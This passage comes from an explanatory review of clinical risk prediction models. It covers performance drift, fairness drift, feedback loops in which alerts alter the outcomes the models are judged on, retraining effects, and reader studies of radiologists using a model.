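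Silent tests avoid this problem because no clinician sees the scores. The two silent tests of version 2 found AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86 under Sepsis-3, similar to those from the live systems. This suggests that the alerts didn't inflate the live figures by much, but the patients and methods differed too much for a firm conclusion. Silent tests still miss sepsis that nobody treated, because a patient with no culture or antibiotics on record doesn't count as a case.

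A silent test also can't show whether patients benefit, and the evidence on that is thin. For version 1, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model than without it. Dutta and colleagues cite a study with more encouraging results, by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts began. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts made staff look harder for sepsis, they would have found more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if no additional patient survived.

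## Changes in performance over months and years

Many hospitals were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model ten years after the date of the latest records used to develop it. A model's performance can drift over time, meaning that it changes because the patients, their care, the records or the model itself have changed.

### Causes of drift

The simplest reason a model's performance changes is that the patients change. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11.5% of US veterans having surgery had kidney failure in 2013, compared with 14.6% over the next ten years.

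Disease rates change too. In hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the share of inpatients who developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. By 2012, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter.

Better treatment can have the same effect and may be one reason EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths after heart surgery. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found the same pattern among patients in their seventies, whose predicted risk rose between 2002 and 2016 while deaths in hospital fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Better anaesthesia and aftercare may explain both trends, because they save lives and may have made surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients.

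Changes in coding and equipment affect a model's inputs. New diagnosis codes were introduced during the covid-19 pandemic. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that models trained on the older codes did worse from 2020 onwards. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The model could therefore perform much worse if a hospital bought new scanners.

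Finally, the vendor may change the model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), cites a study that gave GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of these changes may be random, since language models can answer the same question differently on the same day. But a hospital that tested the model at the start could not assume that the test results still held months later.

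Any of these changes can be slow or sudden. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* contrasts a gradual rise in life expectancy with a rapid fall in deaths after a vaccination campaign. A model can also cause drift, because clinicians act on its predictions.

### How the AUROC can stay flat while the alerts change

A hypothetical model predicts a risk of 4% for 600 patients, 8% for 300 and 32% for 100. In the first year these predictions are correct, so 24, 24 and 32 patients in the three groups have the outcome. The hospital sends an alert for any predicted risk above 10%.

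Staff might then start recording more findings for each patient, so that every predicted risk doubles although the patients are no sicker. Or better care might halve every patient's true risk while the predictions stay the same.

| | First year | Predicted risks double | True risks halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 32 | 56 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 70% | 40% |
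| PPV | 32% | 14% | 16% |
| Average predicted risk | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Observed rate | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The AUROC hardly changes, because the model still ranks the patients in the same order. A calibration check would detect both problems but would not distinguish between them. Nurses would notice four times as many alerts with one problem, and with the other they would notice the same number of alerts but half as many correct ones.

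Recalibrating the model by halving its predicted risks would correct them in both cases. If the predictions had doubled, recalibration would also bring the number of alerts back down to 100. If the true risks had halved, it would not change any alerts, because the highest group would still have a risk of 16%.

### Seven kinds of model in veterans' hospitals

The best-known evidence for this pattern comes from the VA. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) used admissions from 2003 to build seven models of kidney injury, each with a different statistical or machine learning method, and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models came to overestimate risk.

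The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. Those two models also remained well calibrated for more of the patients. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission and reports a similar pattern for them. All the models kept their discrimination but lost calibration. The random forest and neural network lost less, although a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small did about as well as the random forest.

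As the rate of kidney injury fell, the overestimates grew. The models diverged when the relationship between patients' findings and their outcomes changed. The thesis concludes that regression models need more frequent checks. The kidney study advises hospitals to update a model when it is drifting quickly, rather than only once or twice a year.

The ranking of methods may not apply elsewhere, though. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while the tree-based models had calibration slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. A hospital that uses a random forest therefore still needs to check the model.

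Ranking also held up better than calibration in other long records. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later US survey data. By 2024, its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were 21% fewer cases than the model predicted.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a model whose AUROC improved while its bed forecasts got worse. The researchers trained the model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need a bed, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, while its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. The starting error was artificially low because it was measured on the training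 data, but the AUROC would still have given a manager planning beds no warning that the forecasts were getting worse.

### Two German hospitals with a stable AUROC

Some researchers have looked for drift and concluded that it did little harm. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers about 370,000 stays at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. The researchers, some of them from the software company Dedalus HealthCare, trained separate models at each hospital for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis, then tested all six on data from later years.

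| Hospital and condition | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Community hospital, 2018 to 2021** | | | |
| Kidney injury | 14.6% to 17.6% | 22.4% to 26.6% | 0.905 to 0.907 |
| Delirium | 2.2% to 2.6% | 10.8% to 15.4% | 0.976 to 0.962 |
| Sepsis | 1.7% to 1.7% | 11.9% to 17.2% | 0.963 to 0.956 |
| **Specialist centre, 2019 to 2021** | | | |
| Kidney injury | 25.2% to 25.6% | 32.7% to 32.8% | 0.908 to 0.914 |
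| Delirium | 3.3% to 2.9% | 20.6% to 20.5% | 0.947 to 0.936 |
| Sepsis | 3.7% to 3.9% | 12.8% to 12.8% | 0.974 to 0.984 |

None of the differences in AUROC between years was statistically significant. (The AUROCs are so high partly because the study used everything on record up to discharge, including findings from after the patient fell ill.)

At the community hospital, however, sepsis alerts rose by 45% even though sepsis did not become more common. Overdiagnosis (false alerts among patients without the condition) rose for all three conditions, including by about 5 percentage points for sepsis, while underdiagnosis stayed stable. At most 14% of sepsis alerts could have been correct in 2018, and at most 10% in 2021.

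The researchers think the extra alerts came from longer patient records, which gave the models more observations that could trigger an alert. That can't be the whole explanation, because records also got longer at the specialist centre, where overdiagnosis stayed flat. Underdiagnosis fluctuated more there, and the sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic.

Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, mainly among patients with high predicted risks, and slightly for sepsis at the specialist centre. It stayed stable for kidney injury at both sites. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the difference arose because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values and the other two conditions from discharge codes, which are more likely to change with coding policy.

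The researchers conclude that the shifts had no impact on clinical utility, because net benefit did not differ significantly between years. But net benefit gives false alerts very little weight at the threshold they used. The sepsis threshold at the community hospital was a predicted risk of about 2.7%, at which one correct alert counts as much as 36 false ones. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients, nearly all of them false, therefore lower net benefit only as much as losing about 1.5 correct alerts would. The nurses who have to answer 45% more alerts may not agree with that weighting. The researchers chose the threshold at which overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis were most nearly equal, rather than by asking clinicians.

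### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

At the community hospital, alerts rose over years, starting before covid-19, but elsewhere they rose within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first covid-19 patient.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
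|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained there were too many. The paper reports no such pause at the other three health systems in the study. The researcher Karandeep Singh describes alerts "at levels that felt untenable" in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

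Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. That alone would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the removed patients would have had an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced only 953 alerts, or 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% must have come from sicker patients or from the model reacting differently to covid-19.

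The study didn't measure accuracy, so it is not evidence that the model got worse. Many of the patients were dangerously ill, so the alerts may have been right as often as before. The alerts could still have been a problem, because nurses had limited time and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

### Fairness drift

All these figures are for the whole hospital population, so a model could be getting worse for one group without it showing. Davis and colleagues call a change over time in the performance gap between groups "fairness drift". They looked for it in 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million VA patients between 2013 and 2023.

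The researchers trained three random forests on the operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The inputs resembled those of a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and did not include race. The researchers tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 and compared performance between Black and white patients, and between women and men. Women had only 9% of the operations, and other racial groups were too small to analyse.

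They also kept an updated version of each model, which they recalibrated when its calibration across all patients got worse. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

In 2013, AUROC and calibration did not clearly differ between women and men, although the estimates for women were imprecise. At the threshold, however, the readmission model's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, while its sensitivity was 14 points lower. A shared threshold would produce some of this difference anyway, because women had fewer readmissions.

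Over the following decade, accuracy and calibration worsened in all three original models, with the largest declines in the readmission model. The gaps between groups followed no single pattern.

| Gap | Original models | Updated models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened for pneumonia, stable for readmission | Still widened for pneumonia |
| Accuracy, women and men | Widened for all three outcomes | Near its original size for readmission, smaller for death, no change for pneumonia |
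| Calibration, Black and white patients | Mostly stable, with a rise in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission | Much the same |
| Calibration, women and men | Narrowed for death and pneumonia | Stable for pneumonia, but wider than in the original model |

The readmission model had the largest overall decline, but its gaps between Black and white patients stayed stable because it got worse for both groups at a similar rate. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients, which created a new gap. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not remove that gap.

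Women started with higher accuracy than men, so the gap presumably widened because accuracy fell faster for men. A wider gap therefore did not always mean that the group one would worry about was losing out. For the pneumonia model, the gap in calibration narrowed because calibration got worse for men while it stayed stable for women. Recalibration then helped men more than women and left a wider gap than in the original model. Judged only by the gap, the update would seem harmful, although it improved the predictions.

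Recalibrating the readmission model restored its accuracy but pushed its sensitivity, the share of readmissions it flagged, below the 2013 level. The original model's sensitivity had risen over the years, probably because it overestimated risk and flagged more people. Recalibrating the death and pneumonia models stabilised their calibration but did not restore their accuracy.

Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. They also write in the discussion that updating reduced the accuracy gap between men and women for pneumonia, but their results show no such effect. Still, the study is good evidence that a single fairness check before launch is not enough, and that an update that helps patients overall can leave a gap between groups unchanged or widen it.

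### How common drift is

Drift is common but not universal, and the clearest null results concern the AUROC. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained one model on each year of Hong Kong intensive care data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The best, at 0.881, used data from 2013. Using ten-year-old data lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. For deaths, however, the study compared only how well the models ranked patients by risk, which Van Calster and colleagues say is usually less vulnerable to change than calibration.

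A model's ability to rank patients by risk can also decline. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which four models that predict in-hospital death stayed useful for more than a year after training, then gradually got worse on several measures, including the AUROC. A test that stopped after 12 months might not have detected this decline.

A model can also be poorly calibrated from the start, rather than drifting over time. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* tested a newer version of EuroSCORE at a Latin American heart surgery centre. In every year from 2019 to 2025, between 1.9 and 4.3 times as many patients died as the model predicted, with no significant trend. There were only 9 to 24 deaths a year, so the study could easily have missed a modest trend. But the model already predicted far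 too few deaths in the first year, so the main problem was that it did not suit the centre's patients.

Calibration can also get worse and then recover. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score from 2015, unchanged, to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. The number of adolescents who reported an attempt was 18% lower than predicted in 2017, 8% lower in 2019, 2% higher in 2021 and 10% lower in 2023. A calibration check in 2021 alone would have found little error and missed the overprediction in the other three surveys.

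## Models that alter the outcomes they are judged on

Drift can come from the use of the model itself, as well as from changes in patients, treatments or records. Hospitals run these models so that clinicians will act on them, and those actions change what happens to patients. Researchers then judge the model on the changed outcomes, which can make a useful model look bad or a harmful one look good. Developers also use these outcomes to train the next model.

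### How a correct warning becomes a false alarm

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. If a doctor sees the warning and prevents the drop by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, the patient's record will show a high predicted risk but no event. Anyone who later checks the model's accuracy against that record will count the warning as a false alarm.

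Suppose a model flags 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients. Without treatment, the flagged patients have a 40% risk of the event and the other 9,000 have a 2% risk. The hospital first runs the model silently. It then switches on the alerts, and treatment halves the flagged patients' risk.

| | Silent | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 400 | 200 |
| Events among other patients | 180 | 180 |
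| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.033 | 0.011 |

The model gives every patient the same score in both columns. Its measured performance falls only because the alerts prevented 200 events. Even net benefit, which is meant to measure clinical value, falls by two thirds because it counts each prevented event as a false positive.

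A more effective treatment would make the figures worse. If it prevented every event among the flagged patients, PPV and sensitivity would both be zero and the AUROC would be 0.45, slightly worse than random. If the nurses ignored every alert, the PPV would stay at 40%. A manager who compared two wards by PPV would therefore prefer the one where nurses ignored the alerts.

Stanford's deterioration alert may have altered the outcomes it is judged on. If it caused the drop in escalations among patients just above its threshold, a new check of its stated 1 in 5 risk would probably show fewer patients deteriorating than the alert predicts.

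This effect is hard to tell from ordinary drift, since a general improvement in care can also halve the observed risk. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations, because if they usually do, an apparent loss of accuracy may be good news. Methods such as the one in *Prediction Under Interventions* estimate how a model would perform if every patient followed the same treatment strategy. Comparing treated and untreated flagged patients isn't enough, because doctors tend to treat the patients who look worst.

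### Predictions that come true because clinicians act on them

A model can also appear to perform better while harming patients, if clinicians withhold treatment from those it predicts will do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

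In a hypothetical hospital, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months, and the model has an AUROC of 0.60. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to the fast group, whose survival falls to 20%, while the slow group's stays the same. The AUROC rises to 0.71 even though 100 more patients die within six months.

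The researchers' own numerical experiments found similar cases, some with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They also worked out when a change in AUROC means harm:

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
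| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk patients | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, only one group's treatment changes. In the last row, the radiotherapy example, the low-risk patients are treated as before, so the AUROC can rise only if the high-risk patients do even worse.

The table applies only if the model divides patients into just two groups, the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals would meet all three conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation may have done harm.

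They also prove that if a model is calibrated on historical data and stays calibrated after the hospital starts using it to decide on treatment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

A calibration check would therefore catch the problem in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. But it would also flag the model that prevented 200 events. The direction of the error helps distinguish the two cases only if nothing else has changed. The proof doesn't cover models that developers have retrained since treatment changed, which can be both calibrated and useful. It also isn't evidence against a model that a hospital uses only to plan beds.

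The examples are hypothetical, but clinicians do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. They do not show that the score has harmed anyone.

Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Trained on data from 2015 to 2020, it predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital would have no records of transplant patients who received it.

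### Retraining and using several models together

Retraining is a common remedy for drift, but it can undo a model's benefits. If developers retrained the model in the 10,000-patient example on data collected after the alerts went on, it would predict a 20% risk for the flagged patients. That prediction would be correct if the alert threshold were 10%, because those patients would still get treatment. With a threshold of 25%, the model would flag nobody, treatment would stop and the 200 prevented events would return. The next retraining would then raise the predicted risk to 40%, and the alerts would resume.

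*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. In the example, a prediction of 20% is stable at the lower threshold, but no prediction is stable at the higher one. The standard proofs that repeated retraining leads to a stable model require the model to have only a limited effect on the data, so they may not apply to a model meant to prevent events. Even a stable prediction can mislead, because 20% is the risk with treatment. A doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment may decide that the patient doesn't need treatment.

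Vaid, Sawant and colleagues studied this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate models that predict death and acute kidney injury. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, and compared specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

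| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a death model, then retrains it once | The death model loses 9% to 39% specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a death model | The death model loses 8% to 15% specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

In the first scenario, some patients who looked likely to die survived because clinicians acted on the model. The retrained model learns from their records that the same warning signs are less dangerous. In the second, preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the new model for predicting death learns from outcomes that the kidney model has already altered. In the third, a clinician who acts on one model's prediction makes the other model's prediction out of date. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the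 health care setting?* explains that the second prediction would need new data, which can be expensive or impractical to gather.

Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single way of updating models seems to work everywhere. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, they advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it, and to track how and when predictions influence decisions. Their simulation shows that retraining can make a model perform worse, but the number of patients who would be worse off can't be determined from a loss of specificity alone.

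One way to limit the damage may be to retrain the model on the full historical record. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a review by Guan and colleagues, cites a study of feedback loops in which this was more robust than updating on recent data alone, probably because the older records include patients whose care the model never influenced. But older records are also more out of date, so a hospital has to weigh the risk of feedback loops against the risk of ordinary drift.

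### Correct alerts and prevented events

Testing a model on records that its alerts haven't affected avoids the feedback loop but can't show how many events the alerts would prevent. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) examined what such a test measures.

For a model that scores each patient once, the number of true positives is an upper limit on the events it could help prevent. This number can also rank models correctly if treatment reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion. If treatment prevents half of the events, using a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 events, and using one with 80 prevents 40. The ranking can fail when some patients respond to treatment and others don't. For example, two models have the same sensitivity if each identifies 100 of the same 200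 patients who would have an event, but the first can't help prevent any events if the patients it identifies are all too ill to respond to treatment, while the second can if its patients would respond.

Models that score patients repeatedly are harder to assess. A clinician would probably act on the first alert, which would change the patient's later measurements and so the later alerts. The stored records show only what happened without that action. Schuler and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the first alert for each patient.

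The Advanced Alert Monitor scores inpatients every hour for their risk of deterioration. At a 4% threshold, counting every hour gave 28,879 true positives and 406,987 alerts, while counting only first alerts gave 8,351 true positives and 61,753 alerts. Of the two true-positive counts, only the second is a meaningful upper limit on the number of events the alerts could prevent, and it assumes that staff ignore every alert after the first.

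The researchers also simulated a randomised trial with 1,000 patients in each group. Each patient was a point moving along a line under random forces, and the event occurred when the point crossed a mark. Treatment pushed the point back, but could come too late if the point was already moving fast.

| Alert threshold | True positives in stored data | First alerts in stored data | Events prevented in trial | Alerts in trial |
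|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 702 | 908 | 606 | 907 |
| 0.4 | 348 | 435 | 74 | 495 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 136 | 0 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 21 | 27 | 24 |

The stored data predicted the number of alerts fairly well but not the number of prevented events. PPV was slightly higher at a threshold of 0.4 than at 0.2 (80% against 77%), yet alerts at the lower threshold prevented eight times as many events, presumably because they came earlier. The smaller numbers are unreliable. At a threshold of 0.8, 24 alerts apparently prevented 27 events, which must be partly chance because each patient could have only one event. The paper also reports 500 patients in the stored test set, which doesn't fit with 908 first alerts.

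### When the inputs are clinicians' own judgements

Clinicians also influence a model through its inputs. For example, the first Epic sepsis model used their antibiotic orders. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain formally why a model that uses such inputs can have excellent metrics without giving the doctor any new information.

Let Y be the outcome, B the doctor's concern, A the resulting order and V the model's other inputs. For patients with the same V, the order is more common among those who will have the outcome by:

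P(A | Y) − P(A | not Y) = [P(A | B) − P(A | not B)] × [P(B | Y) − P(B | not Y)]

The first bracket measures how much doctors' concern affects ordering, and the second measures how well concern separates patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. Suppose doctors worry about 80% of patients who will have the outcome and 20% of those who won't, and order the test for 90% of the patients they worry about and 10% of the rest. The difference is then (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48, or 48 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the order carries no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's concern and V.

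Adding the order to the inputs improves the best possible prediction by an amount equal to the information that A adds about Y once V is known. A model that comes close enough to the best possible prediction must therefore use the order. However, the model's output adds no information for someone who already knows V and B. The doctor who placed the order knows B, so the improvement doesn't help that doctor, although it may help a colleague who didn't know about the concern.

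A long warning time doesn't solve the problem, because it has two parts:

Time from alert to event = time from alert to the doctor's recognition + time from recognition to event

Suppose a doctor correctly suspects sepsis at 1:00 and orders a test. The model detects the order and sends an alert at 2:00, and the record dates the sepsis to 10:00. The alert came an hour after the doctor suspected sepsis, but it appears to give eight hours' warning. If doctors always behaved this way and were always right, the model's AUROC would be 1.

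The performance of such a model also depends on who places the orders. In another of the paper's examples, one group of clinicians is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each supplies half of the training cases. The model learns to predict a 75% risk for every order. It is 90% accurate for the first group's patients and 60% accurate for the second's. Its predictions are 15 points too low for the first group's orders and 15 points too high for the second's, but these errors cancel when the patients are pooled. A hospital with more of the less reliable clinicians would get a worse model, even if its patients were identical.

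These proofs show what can happen, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from a model's predictions whether it has happened. A routine protocol that triggers tests for abnormal vital signs could produce the same data as a doctor who orders tests out of worry. Telling them apart requires records of when and why clinicians placed each order.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is common. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to published results for full-record models. The first Epic sepsis model's fall to an AUROC of 0.47 before treatment fits this pattern, though part of that fall has other causes.

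Using orders as inputs can also create a feedback loop within one hospital stay. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a test, and the model treats the order as a sign of illness, the next score will rise even if the patient hasn't changed.

### What would test these arguments

The size of a feedback loop depends on how well the treatment works and how often clinicians act on the alerts, and simulations usually have to assume values for both. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, for example, assumed that an intervention would prevent 10% of the hospital readmissions it targeted, equally for all patients, and also tested rates of 5% and 20%. It cites a meta-analysis that found an average reduction of 18%.

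The fall in PPV depends heavily on how often staff act on alerts and how well treatment works. In the 10,000-patient example, the PPV fell from 40% to 20% because staff acted on every alert and treatment halved the risk. If they acted on half of the alerts and treatment prevented 10% of events, the PPV would fall only to 38%, which few hospitals would notice.

A randomised trial can directly measure how a model alters the outcomes it is judged on if the model scores every patient but clinicians see the alerts for only some. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a model that uses heart tracings to identify inpatients at high risk of death, in a trial of 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days in the group with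 alerts and 4.3% in the group without. Among high-risk patients, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). The model's positive predictive value for death would therefore be roughly 30% lower, in relative terms, in the group with alerts.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, another heart-tracing trial, found no such effect. In the alert group, 17.1% of patients had a heart ultrasound, compared with 17.3% in the control group, and deaths did not differ significantly either. If alerts don't change care, the model's accuracy should hold up, but patients don't benefit.

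The trial in which alerts reduced deaths randomised individual patients, so a physician could see alerts for some patients and not for others. If the alerts changed how physicians treated all their patients, the trial would underestimate the alerts' effect. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour randomising hospitals, units or teams, but warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

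Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a more direct test, which assigns predictions to people at random and checks whether their outcomes differ. For outcome rates a and b in two equal groups, they estimate the minimum number of people in each group as:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% would take about 40 patients per group, but detecting the difference between 4.3% and 3.6% would take about 5,900. Trials should be larger than this, because at these minimum sizes they would miss a real effect about half the time. The method assumes that predictions affect everyone equally, so it could miss a model that helps some patients and harms others. Giving sick patients random predictions would rarely be ethical, but hiding alerts at random may be acceptable when nobody knows whether they help.

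A trial with hidden alerts could also test Vaid and colleagues' retraining result. Developers could train one model on patients whose clinicians saw the alerts and another on patients whose clinicians didn't, then compare the two models on new patients with the alerts hidden.

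## Experiments with clinicians who use a model

A trial that hides some of a model's alerts can show whether the model changes what happens to patients, but not why. If nothing changes, the model may have been wrong, or clinicians may have ignored it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the model.

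### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

Clinicians may respond differently to correct and incorrect output, so the accuracy of a clinician with a model has two parts:

Accuracy together = p × (clinician's accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (clinician's accuracy when the model is wrong)

Here p is the share of cases the model gets right, which is the only term that a test on stored data measures.

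Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 90% of X-rays, and so is model A. With the model's help, she is right about 95% of the X-rays it gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong, because its errors look convincing. Together they are right 88.5% of the time, which is worse than either alone. Model B is right only 86% of the time, but its errors are easier to spot, so she is right about 70% of the X-rays it gets wrong and still 95% of the rest. She is right 91.5% of the time with model B, but a hospital that compared only the models' own accuracy would buy model A.

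Researchers use three main designs to measure how well clinicians and a model perform together. In a reader study, clinicians interpret archived images with and without the model, often weeks apart so that they forget the cases. In a vignette trial, clinicians diagnose patients from written descriptions, and the researchers control what advice they see. A trial in routine care randomises real patients or clinicians. It can measure outcomes that matter to patients, but the researchers can't deliberately put errors in the advice, and they may wait years for the results.

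### Radiologists who all saw the same model

In the largest reader study here, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients at Stanford. They varied whether the radiologists saw a model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the reference diagnoses of a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

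The model, from 2019, had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because it combined effects in opposite directions. Seeing the prediction helped when the model gave a disease a probability near zero, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. It also helped when radiologists were unsure, and did harm when they were already confident that the disease was absent.

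Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the radiologists changed their minds, and the results suggest two mistakes. The first is "automation neglect", giving the clinical model's prediction less weight than it deserves. The second is treating that prediction as independent evidence, although the clinical model and the radiologist use the same image.

To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a disease affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the risk at 60%. The model detects the same shadow and also predicts 60%. If its prediction were independent evidence, the combined risk would be 90%. But the prediction adds no new information, so the risk is still 60%. Even if she gave the prediction half the weight of independent evidence, her estimate would rise to 79%. A clinician can therefore trust a model too little in general and still be misled by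 it in a particular case.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the model alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the model's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own reading, many more cases would go to radiologists who can see it.

### Who benefits

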